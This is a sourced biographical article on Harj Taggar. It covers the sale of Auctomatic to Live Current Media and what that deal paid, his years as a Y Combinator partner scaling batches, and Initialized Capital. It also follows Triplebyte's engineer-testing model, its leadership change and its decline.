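# Harj Taggar: Auctomatic, Triplebyte, Y Combinator and the Lightcone podcast

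## Auctomatic: from an Oxford student website to a sale in Canada

Harjeet "Harj" Taggar is a British startup founder and investor, and a managing partner at Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that invests in very young companies. He went through YC's programme twice as a founder, in 2007 with Auctomatic, which made software for online sellers, and in 2015 with Triplebyte, which tested software engineers for employers. He was also a YC partner from 2010 to 2014 and rejoined the firm in 2020, according to *Harj Taggar*, his profile on YC's website.

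YC was a small operation when Taggar first applied. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, ran it with Jessica Livingston and two part-time colleagues. Twice a year they read applications, interviewed the founders they liked and funded a group of companies, which YC calls a batch. It names each batch by season and year, so W07 is the winter 2007 batch. YC gave each company a small amount of money in exchange for shares. In 2012 Taggar put the typical sum at $17,000 to $20,000 and said YC often invested before the founders had worked out an idea, according to *Harj Taggar*, a profile by the journalist Lavina Melwani (2012).

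For the next three months the founders lived nearby, came to YC's dinners and booked office hours, private advice sessions with a YC partner. In 2007 Graham advised every company himself. The batch ended with Demo Day, when founders presented to other investors to try to raise enough money to keep going. Investors had the advantage then. In The Next Web's *Harjeet Taggar and Y Combinator*, an interview from his first years as a partner, Taggar remembered that a few angels (wealthy people who invest their own money) probably had their pick of the best deals.

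YC took common stock, the kind founders hold, while most professional investors ask for preferred stock, which pays out first when someone buys the company. It also stayed out of its companies' later funding rounds, because investing again in some companies could harm the others. Its stake therefore shrank every time a company raised more money, and Taggar said other investors were shocked that YC accepted this.

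### Boso

Taggar studied law at Oxford, where the degree is called Jurisprudence, because his parents hoped he would find a safe corporate career and because programming looked like a poor career choice in Britain around 2000. In *Studying Law to Building Startups in Silicon Valley with Harj Taggar*, he told the podcast host Laurence Bradford (2017) that people commonly expected outsourcing firms in India to flood the market with engineers and push pay down. Within six months he knew he did not enjoy reading and memorising large amounts of text, and he joined a group of students who met to swap ideas for projects.

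In his second year, Harj Taggar started his own project, a website where students could buy from and sell to each other. He called it Boso, short for "buy or sell online", and built it up with Kulveer Taggar. It was much like Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, but it used college email addresses as proof of identity, since a university gives these only to its own people. Harj was betting that students would trust other students not to rip them off. He seems to have been right, at least on a small scale. The site caught on at Oxford, he launched it at other universities, and it got some press.

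Taggar finished his law degree at Oxford, although several accounts have him leaving university to run the startup. According to YC's profile, he graduated in 2006. He told Bradford that legal education in England consists of a three-year undergraduate degree followed by two years of vocational training, and that he completed the degree but gave up the training. Melwani wrote that he "dropped out of law school", and a copy of Wikipedia's article *Harj Taggar* says he attended Oxford's law school "for a few years" and left in 2006. The mistake probably began because Taggar used the words "dropped out" to describe giving up the training.

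He applied to YC straight after graduating. By his account the application was a long shot, because Boso's founders were foreign and had no technical background, and YC had never funded a company from abroad or founders without technical training. According to Wikipedia, YC accepted them on the condition that one of them learn to program, and Harj did. He did not mention this condition to Bradford, but he had learned to program by 2012, when he was building web applications for his own use. YC told the pair that it would fund them if they could come to the United States for three months. British tourists could stay for up to three months, so they went.

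### Three weeks in California

After moving to California, the founders began to feel that Boso, their student marketplace, was too small an idea, and they raised this at Graham's office hours. Graham thought there was a better opportunity in software for small businesses, many of which wanted to sell online but had no easy way to do it. Within three weeks of arriving, the founders had dropped Boso and started on Auctomatic.

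The new product, Auctomatic, was meant to let businesses that sold through eBay and similar sites track their stock, write and post listings, and follow their auctions with one piece of software. The founders knew little about such businesses, so they bought goods from China and tried to sell them on eBay to learn how "power sellers" worked and what problems they had.

Taggar later had doubts about this way of choosing a company. He told The Next Web that trading on eBay had taught them something about their customers, but was no substitute for making something he cared about himself. He also said the goal had been to get rich, which he came to think was the wrong reason to start a company because startups so rarely make anyone rich.

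The Taggars also needed a programmer to write their business software. Graham introduced them to Patrick Collison, who later founded the payments company Stripe, and Collison joined as chief technology officer. Paul Buchheit, the lead developer of Gmail, invested as well, according to Y Combinator's directory entry for Auctomatic.

Accounts differ on who founded Auctomatic, but the documents from the sale name only three people. The buyer, Live Current Media, listed Harjeet Taggar, Kulveer Taggar and Patrick Collison as "the founding members" in its *Form 8-K* (2009), a report that American public companies must file after a significant event. It had named the same three when it announced the deal, as reported in Chief Marketer's *Live Current to Acquire Auctomatic*, and YC's directory has the same list. The Wikipedia article adds a fourth founder, Patrick's brother John Collison, who later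 co-founded Stripe with him.

The share numbers are further evidence that Auctomatic had three founders. Under the sale agreement, the founders were to get 413,604 shares between them if they stayed in their jobs. When one of them resigned, the buyer cancelled 137,868 of those shares, exactly a third, according to Live Current Media's *Form 10-Q* (2010), a quarterly report. John Collison may have helped with the software or been one of the company's eighteen shareholders, but he was not a founder on the same terms as the other three, and none of these documents lists a role for him.

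Kulveer is Harj's brother in the Wikipedia article and his cousin in Melwani's profile. Melwani had interviewed Harj, so cousin is the safer reading.

### What the $5 million came to

The buyer was Communicate.com, a public company in Vancouver that renamed itself Live Current Media a week after the deal closed. It owned a large collection of domain names made of ordinary words, such as perfume.com, cricket.com and karate.com, and tried to build a business on each. Only perfume.com, a discount fragrance shop, brought in much revenue. The two sides signed the agreement on 25 March 2008 and closed the deal on 22 May. In the agreement, Harj Taggar also agreed to represent all of Auctomatic's shareholders.

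Nobody at YC pressed the founders to refuse the sale or made them feel bad afterwards, though the sale, Taggar said, brought YC no great return. An investor with a small stake gains most when a company holds out for a stock-market listing.

Press accounts put the price at $5 million. Live Current reached that figure by adding $2,000,000 in cash to 1,000,000 of its own shares, which the agreement counted at $3.00 each. From the cash it took off $153,305.32 for debts of Auctomatic's that it was assuming, which left $1,846,694.68. It then spread the payments over three years:

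| Date due | Cash | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Closing, 22 May 2008 | $1,046,694.68 | 340,000 |
| First anniversary, May 2009 | $800,000 | 220,000 |
| Second anniversary, May 2010 | none | 220,000 |
| Third anniversary, May 2011 | none | 220,000 |

The sellers were to receive about $2.07 million on the day of the sale, counting their first shares at the full $3.00. Live Current, which lost almost $10 million that year, promised the rest for later. Well over half of the later shares, the founders' 413,604, depended on the founders still working for Live Current at each anniversary.

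The price of $3.00 a share was fair in the quarter when the parties signed. Live Current Media's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2010), lists dealers' bids for the stock of $2.37 to $3.47 in that quarter, the first of 2008, and $2.26 to $3.10 in the quarter of the closing. The stock then collapsed. Bids ranged from 25 cents to $1.34 in the last quarter of 2008, and none went above 41 cents in 2009.

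Live Current did not pay the $800,000 due on 22 May 2009. In August it offered the shareholders convertible notes instead, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a set price. The set price was $0.25, the stock's average over the previous thirty days. At that price, the million shares included in the deal were worth $250,000, down from $3 million, and the whole deal was worth about $2.1 million if Live Current paid all the cash.

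Twelve of the eighteen shareholders accepted the notes, which covered $424,934.40 of the debt, carried 10% interest and were due in May 2010. The other six, who were owed $375,065.60, refused. Live Current did not name the shareholders in either group, so the filings do not show how much Harj Taggar was owed or what he settled for.

Later filings show that Live Current paid less than half of the total debt in the sixteen months after it fell due. Most of what it paid went to two of the founders, who were among the six who had refused notes. Live Current owed the two of them $334,224. It negotiated an end to their employment in August 2009, and they accepted a discount on the debt as part of the settlement. By September 2010 they had received $305,023 in instalments. They also got $60,000 in severance, which the company taking over cricket.com reimbursed. In exchange, they gave up the 183,824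 shares they would have earned by staying on. The third founder had already resigned early in 2009 and lost all 137,868 of his conditional shares. Together, the three founders forfeited almost a third of the million shares in the headline price.

The note holders did worse. Live Current paid them interest for a while but no principal, and when the notes fell due in May 2010 it offered to replace them with new ones, payable in instalments over three years at 8% interest. Seven of the twelve holders accepted, but the five who did not held about two thirds of the debt. At the end of September 2010, Live Current still owed $296,642 on the old notes, $116,334 on the new ones and $40,841 to the four remaining shareholders who had never taken notes. The total, including interest, was about $454,000, and the company had $273,721 in cash.

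In March 2011, five people still held Live Current notes that they could convert into shares at 25 cents each, but the shares were selling for 8 cents. These figures come from a letter in which Live Current's lawyers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to let the company stop publishing accounts. The SEC's staff raised no objection in their *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2011). It is unclear whether the five noteholders ever got their money.

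Live Current got little from the purchase. In June 2009 it wrote off the auction software, which it still carried at $590,973, saying that a year after buying it the company had no strategy, plans or use for it. At the end of that year it wrote off another $2,539,348 of goodwill, the part of the purchase price that it could not assign to any particular asset. Domain Name Wire's *Proxy Battle Launched to Replace Live Current Media Board* (2010) reports that dissident shareholders seeking control of the company complained that the board had spent $5 million on an early-stage business with no revenues. They won the vote in October 2010 by about 14 million to 10 million. Domain Name Wire's *Live Current Management Thrown Out in Shareholder Revolt* (2010) called both the purchase and the old management's venture into Indian cricket "disastrous".

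### Vancouver

The two companies had seemed a good match. A new marketplace usually struggles to find buyers, and Live Current already had them, because people who wanted perfume typed perfume.com into their browsers. It had no good way for outside merchants to upload their stock, list it and deal with those buyers, which was more or less what Auctomatic had built. The plan was to add Auctomatic's software to Live Current's sites and turn them into marketplaces, and Taggar told Bradford that the founders were excited about it.

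He said he landed in Vancouver five days before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The American investment bank's failure on 15 September 2008 turned a credit squeeze into a worldwide panic. Live Current had been starting new projects, including the marketplaces, but now began cancelling such projects to survive.

The company's accounts support his timing. It laid off staff in late 2008 and early 2009, cut its chief executive's salary and sold domain names to raise cash. But Lehman's collapse is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Live Current's short-term assets exceeded its short-term debts by $5.9 million at the start of 2008 and fell short of them by $3.2 million at the end. Some of the decline came from spending on an agreement with the Indian Premier League to build up cricket.com, signed in April, months before the crash. Even in a better market, a company spending at that rate on a shop,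 a cricket site and a new marketplace business would soon have had to choose between them.

Taggar stayed for just under twelve months and worked on a few products that used the Auctomatic software. He told The Next Web that the year "didn't go as well as I had hoped" and taught him that working among unambitious people limits how much a person can learn, though he admitted this might sound harsh. He left in 2009 because he wanted to be in Silicon Valley. He was planning another startup there when Graham emailed a few days before the new year to offer him a job at YC.

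## The first partner Y Combinator hired, 2010 to 2014

In his email at the end of 2009, Graham offered Taggar a part in an experiment. YC was raising a new fund and wanted to back more startups, but Graham still advised all of them himself. Taggar told Bradford that Graham needed to hire someone to find out whether YC would still work if more than one person advised the startups. The answer wasn't obvious, because Graham was a large part of what founders came for. Taggar had moved from England after reading Graham's essays.

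Taggar was reluctant at first. Graham suggested that he come back to California to talk it over, and he attended the first dinner of the winter 2010 batch. He found more founders there than in 2007, and much stronger teams. He told The Next Web that he would have plenty of time for another startup but might never get another chance to work with Graham, so he accepted, at 24, without quite knowing what the job was. By his account, this was less strange than it sounds, because YC was not yet an institution and people expected even YC companies like Dropbox and Airbnb to be bought by Google or a similar company.

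Taggar started in January 2010 on a trial lasting one three-month batch. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit who also worked with YC, announced the hire on 25 February, so YC seems to have decided before the trial ended. Ohanian (2010) wrote in *Welcome Harj* that Taggar was officially in charge of "biz dev", meaning deals with other companies, but would do nearly everything the founders did, including choosing and advising startups. On 12 November, YC made Taggar and Paul Buchheit partners, the first it had added since 2005, according to SiliconANGLE's *Y Combinator Brings In New Partners* (2010). Although the two got the title together, Taggar's usual description as the first non-founding partner is fair, because he had already been doing the work for ten months.

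### The yearly cycle

Twice a year, Taggar locked himself in his bedroom, which was also his office, and did nothing but read applications for a few weeks. He called this the hardest part of the job. The partners then held back-to-back interviews for a couple of weeks to decide whom to fund.

During the three-month batch he mostly gave advice. He helped each company set its goals for that time and choose a measure of progress, such as the number of users. Some founders still needed an idea. With the others he discussed the product, when to launch, how to find users and, towards the end, how to raise money. The aim was to produce as much evidence as possible in three months that the company could succeed.

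Most of this happened in office hours, which he held two or three times a week in slots of about 25 minutes that usually overran. By the time of the Next Web interview, after four batches, he was helping to look after 45 companies with about 110 founders. Giving each company one slot a week would have taken a single adviser almost nineteen hours, not counting email, which helps explain why Graham could not go on alone.

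Taggar chose and advised startups, as all the new partners did. He also negotiated benefits for the whole batch, and said he was the only person at YC who did. These included credits from Amazon's cloud service and from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and direct support from Facebook and Twitter. He sought out investors and matched them with particular companies, which YC had lacked the staff to do before. YC told applicants that groups who applied early had a significant advantage, and Ohanian explained that this was because Taggar had already begun talking to the promising ones. Roush writes in *Y Combinator Adds Buchheit, Taggar as Partners* that he also coordinated YC's operations.

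YC valued the later arrivals for different skills. Buchheit was a celebrated programmer. According to *Welcome Garry and Aaron* (Ohanian, 2012), Garry Tan could both design and program, and had been YC's designer in residence before he became a venture partner in January 2012 alongside Aaron Iba, another programmer. Wikipedia also credits Taggar with an interviewing checklist that YC kept using, but its source is a 2015 article, from when he was promoting a company built on better interviews.

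### From 36 companies to 84, and back to 47

Geoff Ralston, then YC's president, wrote in *Welcome Aaron and Harj* (2020), the notice of Taggar's return, that Taggar had first joined to work on scaling YC "beyond 25 companies a batch". According to Taggar's author biography at *Entrepreneur*, which dates from his years at Triplebyte, he scaled the programme from 30 companies per cycle to over 100.

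The batch sizes settle most of this. Graham gave the figures for both 2012 batches in a post that VentureBeat quoted, and the figure for summer 2013 in *Startup Investing Trends* (2013). YC also published the last two figures below, in *YC Portfolio Stats* (Altman, 2014) and *YC Stats* (Mañalac, 2015). The rest come from press reports on Demo Day: the Los Angeles Times' *Star investors (and other stars) come out for Y Combinator’s Demo Day* (2010) and Xconomy's *Y Combinator’s Summer 2011 Demo Day* (2011), *Y Combinator Unleashes 47 New Startups, From the Cloud to the Crowd* (2013) and *Y Combinator’s Winter 2014 Class* (2014). The Los Angeles Times counted 36 companies in the summer 2010 batch, while Xconomy, a year later, put the number at 34.

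| Batch | Companies | Taggar's position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | 36 | full-time |
| Winter 2011 | 43 | full-time |
| Summer 2011 | 63 | full-time |
| Winter 2012 | 66 | full-time |
| Summer 2012 | 84 | full-time |
| Winter 2013 | 47 | full-time |
| Summer 2013 | 53 | part-time |
| Winter 2014 | 67 | part-time |
| Summer 2014 | 85 | part-time or gone |
| Winter 2015 | 114 | gone |

Ralston's description is accurate, but the one in *Entrepreneur* is not, because no batch passed 100 companies until winter 2015, after Taggar had left. It is still wrong if "cycle" means a whole year, because although the two batches of 2011 add up to 106, summer 2010 alone already had more than 30.

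According to YC's profile, Taggar left in 2014, but he stopped working full-time a year earlier. In *Welcome Kevin, Michael, Steve, Dalton, and Andrew*, Graham (2013) announced on 16 May that Taggar was going off to travel and eventually start a company, and would stay on as a part-time partner. Taggar's own figure of "almost four years" therefore seems to include some of the part-time period.

The table also shows that growth was uneven. In December 2012, Graham wrote that "more things than usual broke" when the batch grew from 66 companies to 84 that year, and he could not say why 66 had been fine and 84 was not. YC cut the next batch to 47 by being pickier. By June 2013 he had concluded that YC had been using "an n² algorithm", meaning that the work grew with the square of the number of companies. Under that rule, the 27% increase from 66 companies to 84 would mean 62% more work. Graham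 didn't say which work he meant, but one plausible reading is that every partner was trying to keep up with every company, so hiring partners for a larger batch multiplied the partner-company relationships instead of dividing the work.

Graham called the solution "sharding", a term for splitting a database into parts that separate machines can handle. Ralston (2021) describes how YC split the batch into smaller groups, each with partners who could get to know its companies well, while everyone still met for talks. Graham guessed that with this change YC could grow another two or three times before something else broke. The winter 2015 batch was a little more than twice the size of the one he was describing.

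The experiment that began with Taggar succeeded, but adding advisers was not enough, and YC also had to stop treating the batch as one group. It is hard to tell how much of the solution was his. He told Bradford that the part of the job that interested him most was changing how batches were structured to fit more companies, but Graham and Ralston both write about what "we" did. By the time he went part-time, YC had ten partners and eight part-time partners, and they deserve some of the credit.

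### Instacart, Zenefits and the second-time founder

Taggar said the main thing he learned in these years was how hard it is to predict which startups will succeed. In a radio interview published as Y Combinator's *Triplebyte's Harj Taggar on the Second-Time Founder Syndrome* (2015), he gave the examples of Instacart, which delivers groceries, and Zenefits, which handled health insurance and other staff benefits for employers. Both had solid founders and a plausible idea, but they arrived with very little software, while many other companies had already launched something. He could remember nothing that made either stand out in its batch.

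A little evidence from the time supports him, at least on Zenefits. Xconomy's reporter at the winter 2013 Demo Day singled out a gesture-controlled armband, a service for renting out cars parked at airports, software for hospital shift changes and a company with a clever logo. He mentioned Zenefits only in a list of trends, where he put it with another startup under corporate HR outsourcing.

This led Taggar to warn that people who, like him, have watched hundreds of startups naturally want their next idea to be huge, and can start choosing ideas by how impressive they will sound to friends who know about startups. He called this "second-time founder syndrome" and thought it was worst in Silicon Valley. His remedy was for founders to work on a problem they personally want to solve.

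He had noticed something similar years earlier in other people. He told The Next Web that founders with business or academic backgrounds often picked startup ideas that sounded good in a business plan but for which they could not name ten passionate users. In the same interview he said he wanted his next company to have the potential for as much impact as YC, which he admitted was a daunting bar. That bar may have led him to reject many dull but workable ideas.

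Two successes are enough to refute a strict rule, such as "never fund a company without software", but they can't show that unfinished or dull-sounding companies do better than others. Taggar picked these two knowing how they had turned out, and he didn't mention the equally unremarkable companies that failed. A proper test of his claim would compare the partners' ratings of every company at the start of a batch with the results.

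Zenefits "didn't stand out" among companies YC had already chosen from a large pool of applicants. YC accepted fewer than 3% of applicants in summer 2014, and it had deliberately raised its standards for the batch that included Zenefits. Selection may separate plausible companies from hopeless ones quite well and still fail to rank the plausible ones.

That weaker claim seems right to me, given what others at YC have said. Livingston told VentureBeat after twenty batches that one of the things that had surprised her most was how hard it was to predict the billion-dollar companies. Graham's figures from June 2013 show why this difficulty matters so much. YC had funded 564 startups, and investors or buyers had put a known price on 287 of them. Those 287 were valued at $11.7 billion in total, and ten of them accounted for $8.6 billion of it. With so few large winners, even an experienced partner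 has few examples to learn from.

Taggar's biography in *Entrepreneur* complicates this story by calling him the first seed investor in both Instacart and Zenefits. A seed investment is one of the first a startup takes. Either he saw more in the two companies than he later remembered, or he was investing in so many that they happened to be included.

### Initialized Capital

In 2011 Taggar, Tan and Ohanian set up Initialized Capital with $7 million as a side project to their work at YC, according to Mathews (2022), in *Early-stage VC firm Initialized Capital loses last co-founder*. The first fund made early investments in Instacart, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and GOAT, a marketplace for trainers. Tan later said that it returned nearly sixty times their money to its outside investors, which would be around $400 million on $7 million. The figure is Tan's own, but early shares in Coinbase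 and Instacart make a very large return believable.

In 2013 the three raised a second fund of $39 million, according to an SEC filing that VentureBeat found. Initialized was free to invest outside YC, but VentureBeat expected the partners to have "unrivaled access" to the most promising startups in each batch. This was an advantage for Initialized, but it could be a serious problem for a startup in the batch that the partners passed over. Investors at Demo Day knew that YC's partners had spent three months with these companies, and could reasonably wonder why none of the partners had invested.

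Graham (2014) conceded the point that January in *New YC Partner Investment Policy*, though he wrote about partners' investments in general and did not name Initialized. He explained that partners had invested in YC's startups since the first batch. This was harmless at first, when he was the only one investing and chose haphazardly. As more partners joined and took more care to pick winners, outsiders could read their investments as a sign of what YC really thought. By "the last couple batches", he wrote, this was making it harder for startups without partner investments to raise money. Under the new rule, partners could not invest in the first $500,000 a company raised until three weeks after Demo Day, by which time its fundraising had usually succeeded or failed.

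YC itself had long avoided investing in its companies' later funding rounds for much the same reason, so it is surprising that YC took so long to adopt the rule for partners.

It also proved too weak. In September 2014 Sam Altman, who had succeeded Graham as YC's president, wrote in *YC Investment Policy and Email List* that partners investing during the batch "still caused issues", both as conflicts of interest and as signals to other investors. He made partners wait to invest until some time after Demo Day or until a company's Series A, usually its first large funding round. He allowed exceptions, for instance when a good company was about to run out of money and nobody else would invest. Taggar left Initialized that year to found his own company.

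## Triplebyte: hiring engineers by test instead of CV

When Taggar was a partner at YC, every company that finished the programme complained to him that it could not find enough engineers. After his travels he began talking with two friends, Ammon Bartram and Guillaume Luccisano, the engineers behind Socialcam, a YC-funded video-sharing app. By Taggar's account, the two had scaled it to 100 million users on their own. The design software company Autodesk bought Socialcam for $60 million in 2012, according to VentureBeat's *Triplebyte raises $35 million to match engineers with employers*. The three started Triplebyte in 2015 and took it through YC's summer batch that year.

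Bartram and Luccisano had both struggled to get their first engineering jobs in Silicon Valley. Luccisano had come from France. Bartram had been homeschooled on a farm in western New York. The first year he applied to college, every school rejected him, and he ended up at a little-known one with 22 computer science students. He later told Triplebyte's users that he had applied for over 100 jobs in the summer after he graduated. He finally got one at Justin.tv, the live-video site that became Twitch, because it interviewed applicants who completed a programming challenge. Taggar told Bradford that Justin.tv took chances on people like Bartram because it could not compete for those with the best CVs.

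The founders thought employers had sensible reasons to go by CVs. In *A conversation with newly named CEO, Ammon Bartram*, Bartram told Garry Tan that interviewing one person can take eight hours of engineers' time, and that people with degrees from famous universities are better on average. But most programmers don't have such degrees, so a company that filters this way misses many good ones. No company has time to test every applicant. Triplebyte's idea was to test each engineer once, on behalf of many employers.

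Taggar compared this to YC, which vouches to investors for founders who have no connections. He also expected Triplebyte to learn, as a by-product, what every company was hiring for and how to run a good technical interview. The idea met his test for second-time founders, because two of the three founders had experienced the problem themselves.

### From the quiz to the job offer

Engineers started with an online multiple-choice test that asked what was happening in short pieces of code. About 20% of those who finished it did well enough to get an interview, usually within three or four days. The interview took place over Google Hangouts and lasted just over two hours. The assessment was credential-blind because the interviewer knew nothing about the candidate's education or past employers.

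Triplebyte had done about 2,000 interviews by the time Bartram described the format in Y Combinator's *Hiring Engineers with Ammon Bartram* (2017). Each interview had four parts of roughly half an hour each. The candidate wrote a program from a clear specification, answered questions on academic computer science, looked for bugs in a large, unfamiliar codebase, and designed a web system whose requirements the interviewer then changed. Triplebyte took the debugging exercise from Stripe, Patrick Collison's payments company.

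Interviewers also followed a decision tree that set out what help they could give. Bartram had found that some friendly, confident candidates got hints without anyone noticing. When they said something almost right, the interviewer would instinctively correct it.

Bradford had read on Triplebyte's website that 1% of applicants passed the whole evaluation, and Taggar did not correct her. If the 1% and the 20% are shares of the same applicants, about one interviewee in twenty passed, and Triplebyte spent about forty hours interviewing for each engineer it recommended.

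Triplebyte then had to decide which companies to send candidates to. Taggar said the founders had learned that engineers can't be ranked on a single scale from bad to great. One may write careful, well-designed code slowly, while another is fast but weak on theory. Companies say they want people who are good at everything, but in practice each chooses some strengths over others. Triplebyte therefore had each company's engineers fill in a technical questionnaire and compared their answers with candidates' results.

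Bartram had evidence that this step was necessary. Triplebyte sent the same engineers to several companies and found that the companies agreed on them roughly as often as online reviewers agree on films. One company would call a candidate the best it had seen in months, and another would reject the same person. Even the strongest candidates passed only about 80% of their interviews.

A candidate might get a list of nine suitable companies. Taggar said Triplebyte encouraged people, on average, to take a first call with five, visit three for final interviews and choose between two offers. The companies skipped their usual phone screens, so offers could arrive within ten days of the introductions, but the process could also take much longer. *The Triplebyte data download doesn’t give you all your data* describes an engineer's three months from the quiz to final negotiations, and calls the staff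 "extremely competent and helpful" throughout.

Triplebyte originally charged employers only when they hired someone. According to *Triplebyte*, a machine-written history of the company, the fee was 25% of the engineer's first-year salary, and Triplebyte refunded it if the hire did not work out within six months. The history is weak evidence for the exact terms because it is machine-written.

### How the founders checked the test

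The founders wrote the first version of the test by guessing which questions would work. They gave it to friends they knew to be good engineers and to a random sample of people from Craigslist, and the friends did better. This was a very low bar, because many people picked at random cannot read code. A test could separate them from working engineers without being able to tell a good engineer from a mediocre one.

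The next check was much better. During Triplebyte's first month, the founders interviewed the first 300 people who passed the test, without knowing their scores, which could have biased their judgment. When they later compared the scores with the interview results, they found that the scores were "really predictive" of interview performance, though Taggar gave no figure for how closely they matched.

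Over the following year they repeated the comparison, kept the questions that best predicted interview results and replaced the others. Repeating it on new people was sensible because, with enough questions, a few will match the results of any 300 people by luck, and those will usually fail on the next group.

However, the founders checked the test against Triplebyte's own interview, not against how well people later did their jobs. If the interview overrated a skill, the test would come to overrate it too. Triplebyte also never interviewed the people who failed the test, so it could not tell how many good engineers it was turning away, the same problem the founders disliked in CVs. They could have measured this by interviewing a small random sample of those who failed.

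The case for Triplebyte therefore depends largely on how good its interview was. Bartram said employers gave the company feedback on their own interviews and on how people did once hired. From this he concluded, surprisingly, that easy questions worked better than hard ones. Asking a candidate to build the board and pieces of a checkers game measured skill more consistently than a puzzle about splitting a string of letters into words. Solving the puzzle revealed more about a candidate, but too many good engineers failed it.

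Triplebyte also tried having engineers talk about their past projects for up to an hour, which many engineers think would be fairer than a test. The scores mostly reflected how well people told a story. Bartram said they predicted job performance far less well than a simple programming task did, and that he didn't like this result.

These findings are useful if right, but Bartram gave no numbers for them in the interview. He spoke of analysing thousands of candidates, yet Triplebyte had interviewed only about 2,000 people, most of whom had not passed. It could have had data on job performance only for the much smaller number whom employers hired, so most of its evidence must have come from comparing one interview with another.

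Bartram acknowledged that an interview measures how quickly someone solves small problems, while the job is to solve large, sprawling ones over a long time. Recent graduates, who have been practising, often do better on typical interview questions than engineers with eight or ten years' experience. The bug hunt was partly meant to correct for this, since finding faults in other people's code is a skill that comes with experience.

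Blind interviews could also remove only some of the bias in hiring. Bartram warned Tan that software trained on old CVs and hiring decisions would repeat the old system's mistakes. Triplebyte ignored CVs, but its candidates still had to pass the employers' own interviews, and Bartram said companies made offers to people with impressive CVs even when they interviewed less well. If Triplebyte tuned its process to please those companies, some of the old preference for credentials would have returned.

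### Who got hired

By April 2019, Triplebyte had more than 500 clients, which had hired over 1,000 engineers through it since 2015, VentureBeat reported. In October 2019, Bartram told Tan that around 200,000 people had taken the assessment. That is roughly one hire for every 200 people tested.

Bartram was proudest of the rate at which Triplebyte's candidates passed employers' interviews, which he said was about twice that of candidates from other sources. He was talking to Tan, whose firm Initialized had invested in Triplebyte, and neither man explained how the company had calculated this. If the figure is right, employers needed about half as many final interviews per hire, which would have saved them a lot of time.

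It doesn't show that Triplebyte found better engineers than a CV screen plus an ordinary phone interview would have. Its candidates had already passed a two-hour technical interview, and Triplebyte sent them only to companies likely to want them. A fair comparison would need a group of applicants whom employers had screened just as thoroughly in the usual way.

Bigger companies saw the service as a useful check on their own screening. A speaker from Triplebyte told Software Engineering Daily (2017) that Facebook was "explicitly interested" in using Triplebyte to meet people who had already failed Facebook's hiring process.

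Bartram remembered a warehouse forklift driver, the kind of person the founders most wanted to help, who had taught himself to program and had never met another programmer in person until his interview, which Bartram thought was at Instacart. The driver got the job. According to a 2022 copy of Triplebyte's home page, *Engineering Job Search*, "hundreds of engineers" had found work through its assessments without a degree or previous engineering job.

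Triplebyte compares well with at least one rival on volume. Interviewing.io offers engineers practice interviews and introduces some of them to employers. It had led to nearly 100 hires in under five years, according to Azoulay, Reavis and King (2023), in *Interviewing.io*. They classed 40% of those hires as "nontraditional", meaning women, people of colour and people from working-class backgrounds. Triplebyte's "hundreds" is a count of something different, so the two companies' records on widening access can't be compared directly.

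### The money, and a new chief executive

Triplebyte raised about $3 million in 2015. In February 2018 it raised another $10 million from investors including Initialized, which Taggar had helped set up, and Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo (Boslet, 2018, *Triplebyte raises $10 mln from Initialized Capital, Caffeinated Capital, Marissa Mayer, others*). In April 2019 it raised $35 million in a round led by YC Continuity, a fund YC had created to invest in later rounds, which it had previously stayed out of.

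Triplebyte had raised a total of $48.1 million, according to Anderson (2019) in *Triplebyte Raises $35 Million To Connect Engineers With Jobs*. A year later, Ralston wrote that it had raised "over $50 million across three funding rounds". The three announced rounds add up to less than that, so the lower figure is safer.

When the last round closed, Taggar was still chief executive. Revenue had tripled in a year to more than $1 million a month, and the staff had grown from 20 to 40. Taggar had told Bradford that Triplebyte would soon open in Seattle, New York and Chicago, but more than two years later he was still describing expansion beyond the San Francisco Bay Area as a plan for the new money.

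Bartram replaced Taggar as CEO within months. The machine-written history dates the change to August 2019 and lists a company announcement titled "New Triplebyte Founder Roles: Ammon as CEO, Harj as Chairman". By October, Tan was calling Bartram the "newly named CEO". Ralston wrote that Taggar moved to an advisory role at the end of the year. So Taggar seems to have been chairman for a few months and then an adviser, though it is unclear whether he kept a seat on the board.

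Neither man seems to have explained the change publicly. Bartram spoke to Tan at length about his childhood, his first job and Triplebyte's plans, but didn't discuss why he had taken over.

### Subscriptions and public profiles

Under Bartram, Triplebyte moved away from placement fees and began selling subscriptions that let employers search its database of engineers and contact them directly. Subscriptions bring in steadier income because employers pay whether or not they hire anyone, but this also gives the seller less of a stake in each match. They also require a large and active pool of engineers, since a company soon stops paying once it has contacted everyone suitable.

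Triplebyte could build a larger pool more easily if engineers used their results elsewhere. On a Friday evening in May 2020, Bartram emailed users to say that each would get a public profile with its own web address, much like a LinkedIn page. The profiles would advertise good results without showing scores, and would go live in a week for everyone who had not opted out. *Public Triplebyte Profiles* (2020), a blog post that quotes the announcement, pointed out that changes to the privacy settings apparently took 30 days to process.

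Many users had jobs, and a public Triplebyte profile would suggest to their employers that they were looking for another. Bartram cancelled the feature within days, before any profiles had gone public, and sent out an apology, which he began by saying he had "screwed up badly". He wrote that employers might retaliate against people who were job-hunting and that he should have seen this from the beginning. He added, "As CEO, this is my fault. I made this decision."

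Bartram gave two causes, though he considered neither an excuse. The profiles had grown out of certificates that engineers could already choose to share, and he had not grasped the significance of making the profiles public by default. The company was also rushing to cope with the pandemic, which had destroyed parts of its business. At least one user, the programmer Jason C. McDonald, liked the apology and reprinted the whole email in a post called *How to Apologize*.

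Taggar had stepped down as chief executive at least seven months earlier and rejoined YC in April. Nothing in Bartram's account suggests that Taggar was involved in the decision.

### Why the company ran out of money

The fullest explanation comes from Rachel, who was Triplebyte's head of product for its last two years and later co-founded the recruiting firm Otherbranch. In her post-mortem, quoted in the machine-written history, she traces the trouble to the pressure to grow. Early Triplebyte had been "break-even or sometimes profitable" on revenue of about $5 million to $10 million a year. That would be enough for a small private company, but investors who had put in nearly $50 million needed something much larger.

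According to Rachel, Triplebyte never found a way to attract the right engineers in large numbers. Its main attempt was Screen, which let employers test their own applicants for free and then invited those applicants to open Triplebyte accounts. On Product Hunt, Bartram listed Screen as "Free Forever" and promised scores calibrated against more than 220,000 engineers.

Screen brought people in. One user in India sent 15,000 students through it on Christmas Eve and crashed the website. But most paying clients wanted experienced engineers in the United States. By the time Triplebyte realised that Screen wasn't working, it no longer had the money to try something else. Rachel also blamed the company's privacy mistakes largely on desperation to make the new model succeed.

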